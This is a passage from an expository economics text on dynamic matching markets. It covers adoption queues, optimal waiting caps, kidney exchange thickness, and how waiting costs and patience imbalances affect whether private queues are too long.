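Bando and Kawasaki therefore define temporal stability so that nobody can undo past contracts, and people who object to this year's matches must propose a new match for this year. The outcome in which a₂ takes the domestic job is stable under this definition. Next year she can't undo the year she has already worked, and she doesn't want a second one. She is also right not to hold out for the foreign job, since the domestic firm would train a₁ to compete with her.

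Learning can also make early jobs attractive, which Kadam and Kotowski offer as a new explanation of why hiring moves earlier in markets where people deal with each other over several periods. In a simple example, a student will be worth either 10 or 0 to a firm, with equal chances, and the firm will be worth the same to her. They can find out which only by working together. At the official hiring date, each also has a safe alternative worth 6. If they wait until then, both choose the safe alternative, because working together is worth 5 on average.

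If they try a summer job first, half the time they discover a match worth 10 to each of them, and otherwise they part and take the 6, so each gets 8 on average. In Li and Rosen's market people signed early to avoid risk, and in Du and Livne's they did so because they feared better-qualified newcomers. In this example, the two start early because they can still change their minds.

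## Child adoption and the choice of how long to wait

An adoption is meant to last, so families and birth mothers have to decide how long to wait for a better match before they commit. *Optimal dynamic matching* (Baccara, Lee and Yariv, 2020) models this choice and draws on data from an American adoption facilitator, which about 11 new families and 13 new birth mothers joined each month. Waiting is expensive for both sides. Until they find a match, families keep a lawyer on retainer and pregnant women pay their own living and medical costs, which the adoptive parents often take over after the match.

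In Doval's basic market, everyone knows who will arrive and when the market ends, but here the market never closes and nobody knows who will come next.

### Like with like

In each period, one family and one birth mother arrive. The family is type H with probability p and type L otherwise, and every birth mother prefers H. The birth mother is type h with probability p and type l otherwise, and every family prefers h. The types could stand for the family's wealth and the child's sex, for example. The model takes these preferences as given. Everyone stays until they match, and each period of waiting lowers their payoff by c.

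The values below come from a numerical example by Baccara and colleagues, multiplied by 100. As in their example, p is 0.3. The cost of waiting is 8.

| | Value of matching with H or h | Value of matching with L or l |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To an H family or h mother | 300 | 100 |
| To an L family or l mother | 100 | 0 |

If everyone were present at once, a stable matching would pair H with h until one of these types ran out. In a large market with the same p on both sides, nearly everyone would match with their own type. This also gives the highest total value, since an H–h pair and an L–l pair are worth 600 together, compared with 400 for an H–l pair and an L–h pair.

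Under spot matching, the two people present in each period match whatever their types, so 42 per cent of pairs are mismatched (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Each mismatched pair loses 100 compared with matching like with like. The average loss is therefore 42 per period, out of the 180 that the market could produce if everyone matched with their own type without waiting.

### How many pairs should wait

An organiser who wants to maximise total value, net of waiting costs, should match every H–h and L–l pair immediately, because delaying could only lead to mismatches later. This leaves equal numbers of either H families and l mothers or L families and h mothers. If two H–l pairs are waiting and an L–h pair arrives, the organiser can match an H with the h and the L with an l, which leaves one H–l pair in the queue. If another H–l pair arrives instead, the queue grows to three.

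Baccara and colleagues prove that the best policy sets a cap, k, on the number of waiting pairs. When a newcomer takes the queue over the cap, the organiser makes one mismatched pair. The queue can hold up to k pairs of either kind, so it has 2k + 1 possible states. It is equally likely to move in either direction, and in the long run it spends equal time in each state.

A mismatch happens only if the queue is full and another pair of the same kind arrives. The chance of this in any period is 2p(1 − p)/(2k + 1). The average number of pairs waiting is k(k + 1)/(2k + 1), and each costs 2c per period. If U is the 200 that two good matches add over two mismatches, the average loss per period is

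[p(1 − p)U + 2k(k + 1)c] / (2k + 1).

Raising the cap from k − 1 to k reduces this loss as long as k² is less than p(1 − p)U/2c. The best cap is therefore the largest whole number no greater than

√(p(1 − p)U / 2c).

In the example this is √2.625, or about 1.6, so the organiser should never keep more than one pair waiting.

### How long people wait when they decide for themselves

Now suppose people can refuse a match, and those who have waited longest get the first choice of newcomers. An H family that arrives with an l mother can match with her for 100 or queue for an h mother, worth 300. An h mother arrives every 1/p periods on average, so the family in kth place expects to wait k/p periods, at a cost of kc/p. It waits if this is less than its gain of G = 200. The longest queue is therefore the largest whole number no greater than

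pG / c.

This is 7.5 in the example, so up to seven pairs wait. The seventh family expects to spend 187 on waiting to gain 200. Like single people who meet at random, families follow a threshold rule, but their threshold is a place in the queue.

| | Most pairs waiting | Average wait, in periods | Mismatched pairs | Loss per period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone matches at once | 0 | 0 | 42% | 42 |
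| Best policy | 1 | 0.7 | 14% | 24.7 |
| People decide for themselves | 7 | 3.7 | 2.8% | 62.5 |

With these numbers, people who decide for themselves lose more in total than they would if the organiser banned waiting. But if L families and l mothers didn't care whom they matched with, each mismatch would cause twice the loss. The total loss would then be 84 per period under a ban, compared with about 65 when people decide for themselves. Even so, Baccara and colleagues prove that the private queue limit is never below the best one, and that it is strictly higher when the loss from waiting is small enough.

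### Who pays for the long queue

The seventh family compares only its own cost of 187 with its own gain of 200. It ignores that refusing to match deprives an l mother of an H family she could have had at once and lengthens the queue for H families that arrive later. It also ignores a benefit, since an h mother who arrives later will find an H family ready for her. In Doval's two-period market, people's decisions to stay or leave also affect others in ways they have no reason to consider.

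To see why the harm outweighs the benefit, suppose each period of waiting lowers a participant's payoff by 70. An H family would then lose 233 on average by waiting to gain 200, so it matches with an l mother at once. An organiser could make the two of them wait for the next h mother. She would gain 200 if she arrived with an L family, which has a 70 per cent chance, so her average gain is 140. The l mother's loss alone would average 233.

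Economists first studied this problem in queues for a service, where only the customers make choices. Che illustrates Naor's 1969 analysis with a service worth 5 to each customer, minus 1 for each unit of time spent in the queue. On average, one customer arrives and one is served per unit of time. Customers keep joining until there are five in the queue, but a limit of two would be best, because everyone who joins makes later customers wait longer.

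In 1985 Hassin suggested serving the latest arrival first. The customer who has waited longest then decides whether to stay, and that decision affects no one else. For a service queue, this gives exactly the best limit. In the adoption model, it gives a limit of two pairs rather than one. The resulting loss of 27.6 is much closer to the loss under the best policy than to the loss under the ordinary queue.

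But people could leave and rejoin a queue that serves the latest arrival first to regain their priority, and those who had waited longest would resent it. In *An Experiment on Behavior in Queues*, Baccara, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that participants behaved almost rationally when the earliest arrival was served first but were too selective when the latest was. This reduced the difference in welfare between the two rules. In the adoption model, a tax on waiting can also achieve the best outcome, with the revenue returned to the participants.

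### When waiting makes more matches possible

In the adoption model everyone eventually finds a partner, and people wait only for a better one. In other markets, some people may leave without a partner. An organiser who delays matches keeps more people in the market, which economists call making it thicker, and this can increase the number of matches.

*Thickness and Information in Dynamic Matching Markets* (Akbarpour, Li and Oveis Gharan, 2020) studies this effect in a market that is not divided into two sides, so any two people may be compatible. One example is kidney exchange, where each patient joins with a donor who can't give to them and looks for another such pair to swap with. An earlier draft, *Dynamic Matching Market Design* (2014), compares two policies in a market that 1,000 people join each period. Each person stays for one period on average, and any two people are compatible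 with probability 1/50.

A greedy policy matches people as soon as it can. Nobody in the remaining pool is compatible with anyone else there, so anyone who runs out of time leaves unmatched. A patient policy matches people only when they are about to leave. About 500 people run out of time each period, and each leaves with a partner, so departures balance the 1,000 arrivals. The pool therefore holds about 500 people, and any given person is compatible with ten of them on average. The chance that someone has no compatible partner is about 1 in 24,000.

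Over 1,000 periods, a million people pass through this market. At least 23,800 of them leave unmatched under the greedy policy, and at most 23 under the patient one.

This calculation is consistent with the case for short queues because people left to themselves would behave differently in the two models. In the adoption model, they wait too long for a desirable partner. In the model used here, all compatible partners are equally good, so people would take the first one they found and an organiser has to make them wait.

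The gain also depends on knowing who is about to leave. Akbarpour and colleagues find that greedy matching is close to optimal when the organiser lacks that information. The organiser could ask people how urgent their case is, but they might exaggerate to get a match sooner. The 2014 draft describes a way of asking that makes honesty nearly optimal for them in large markets, provided they aren't too impatient.

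Evidence from kidney exchange favours matching patients quickly. In *Matching in Dynamic Imbalanced Markets*, Ashlagi, Nikzad and Strack study markets where some patients are much harder to match than others. They prove that once the market is large, greedy matching leads to shorter waits and more matches than any other policy. In data from the American National Kidney Registry, greedy matching produced 1.8 per cent more transplants than matching once a month, and patients waited 16 days less.

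### Impatience can make queues too short

Queues aren't always too long, even in a two-sided market where everyone is free to refuse a match. In *On the efficiency of queueing in dynamic matching markets*, Doval and Szentes (2025) show that whether they are too long depends on why people dislike waiting. In their model, all partners are equally good. A newcomer matches at once if somebody is waiting on the other side, and otherwise chooses whether to queue or leave for good.

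Suppose a match is worth 3 and leaving is worth 1, but people are so impatient that a match after any wait is worth almost nothing to them. Nobody waits, so everyone gets 1. If an organiser made a woman wait, she would get almost nothing, but the next man to arrive would get 3, so together they would have about 3 instead of 2. The organiser would want people to queue no matter how long the line already was.

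This can't happen if waiting has a fixed cost per period, as in the adoption model, because the cost of a long wait then has no upper limit. With discounting, a long wait can at worst reduce the value of a match to zero, so the most a person can lose by waiting is the value of leaving. Like Baccara and colleagues, Doval and Szentes find that private queues are typically too long under fixed costs. The one exception is that sometimes nobody waits when it would be better if one person did.

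When people discount the future, whether queues are too long depends on how the discount rate compares with the rate at which potential partners arrive. Doval and Szentes (2018), in a draft of the same paper, prove that queues are never too long if the discount rate is at least twice the arrival rate. If the discount rate is no higher than the arrival rate, and people are willing to form a queue of five or more, the queue is always too long.

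An adoption agency would therefore need to know why its clients dislike waiting, as well as how much. Legal fees and living costs add up each month, which suggests that queues would be too long. A family that mainly wants a child soon may behave more like the people in the model with discounting.

### When one side can wait longer than the other

The two sides may also lose different amounts by waiting. In the adoption example, suppose each period of waiting reduces a family's payoff by 4 and a birth mother's by 12. The best limit is still one pair, because a pair's total loss hasn't changed. But about 15 H families and about 5 h mothers would now be willing to queue. The average limit rises from 7.5 to 10, so private queues exceed the best limit by even more.

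*Dynamic Matching Under Patience Imbalance* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the extreme case in which one side can wait and the other leaves unless matched immediately. Ride-hailing is similar, since drivers can wait for the next request but riders soon give up. The best policy sometimes reserves high-quality suppliers for high-quality customers who haven't arrived yet. But when people decide for themselves, a low-quality customer may match with a high-quality supplier even when a low-quality supplier is available.

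Here an organiser who can set how partners divide the value of a match can always make private choices produce the best outcome. This would not be possible if both sides could wait. The organiser also cannot do this where law or custom prevents one partner from compensating the other. Chen and colleagues also find that, when people decide for themselves, letting them wait can raise or lower total welfare, depending on how much they lose by waiting and how partners divide the value. In the adoption example, it lowers welfare.

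### Nearly stable and still wasteful

In the adoption example, an H family and an h mother match under every policy if both are present. Static stability requires this match but doesn't determine how long either should wait for the other to arrive. The policies in the table therefore differ widely in when people match, how many pairs are mismatched and how much people lose through delay.

The share of mismatched pairs is also a poor measure of how well the market works. People who decide for themselves come closest to the stable matching of a large one-shot market, with only 2.8 per cent of pairs mismatched, but they lose the most.

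This contrast would be sharper if the waiting cost fell from 8 to 1.6 per period. The private queue could then grow to 37 pairs, and only 0.6 per cent of matches would be mismatched, so the static theory would predict who matches with whom almost perfectly. Yet the loss would still be 60.5 per period, a third of what the market could produce, because people would wait longer and offset nearly all the benefit of the lower cost. The best policy would keep at most three pairs waiting. It would mismatch 6 per cent of pairs but reduce the loss to 11.5 per period.

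When waiting costs are low, the pairs are close to a stable matching, as the defence of the static theory based on search markets suggests. However, the loss from waiting in an ordinary queue never falls much below 60.
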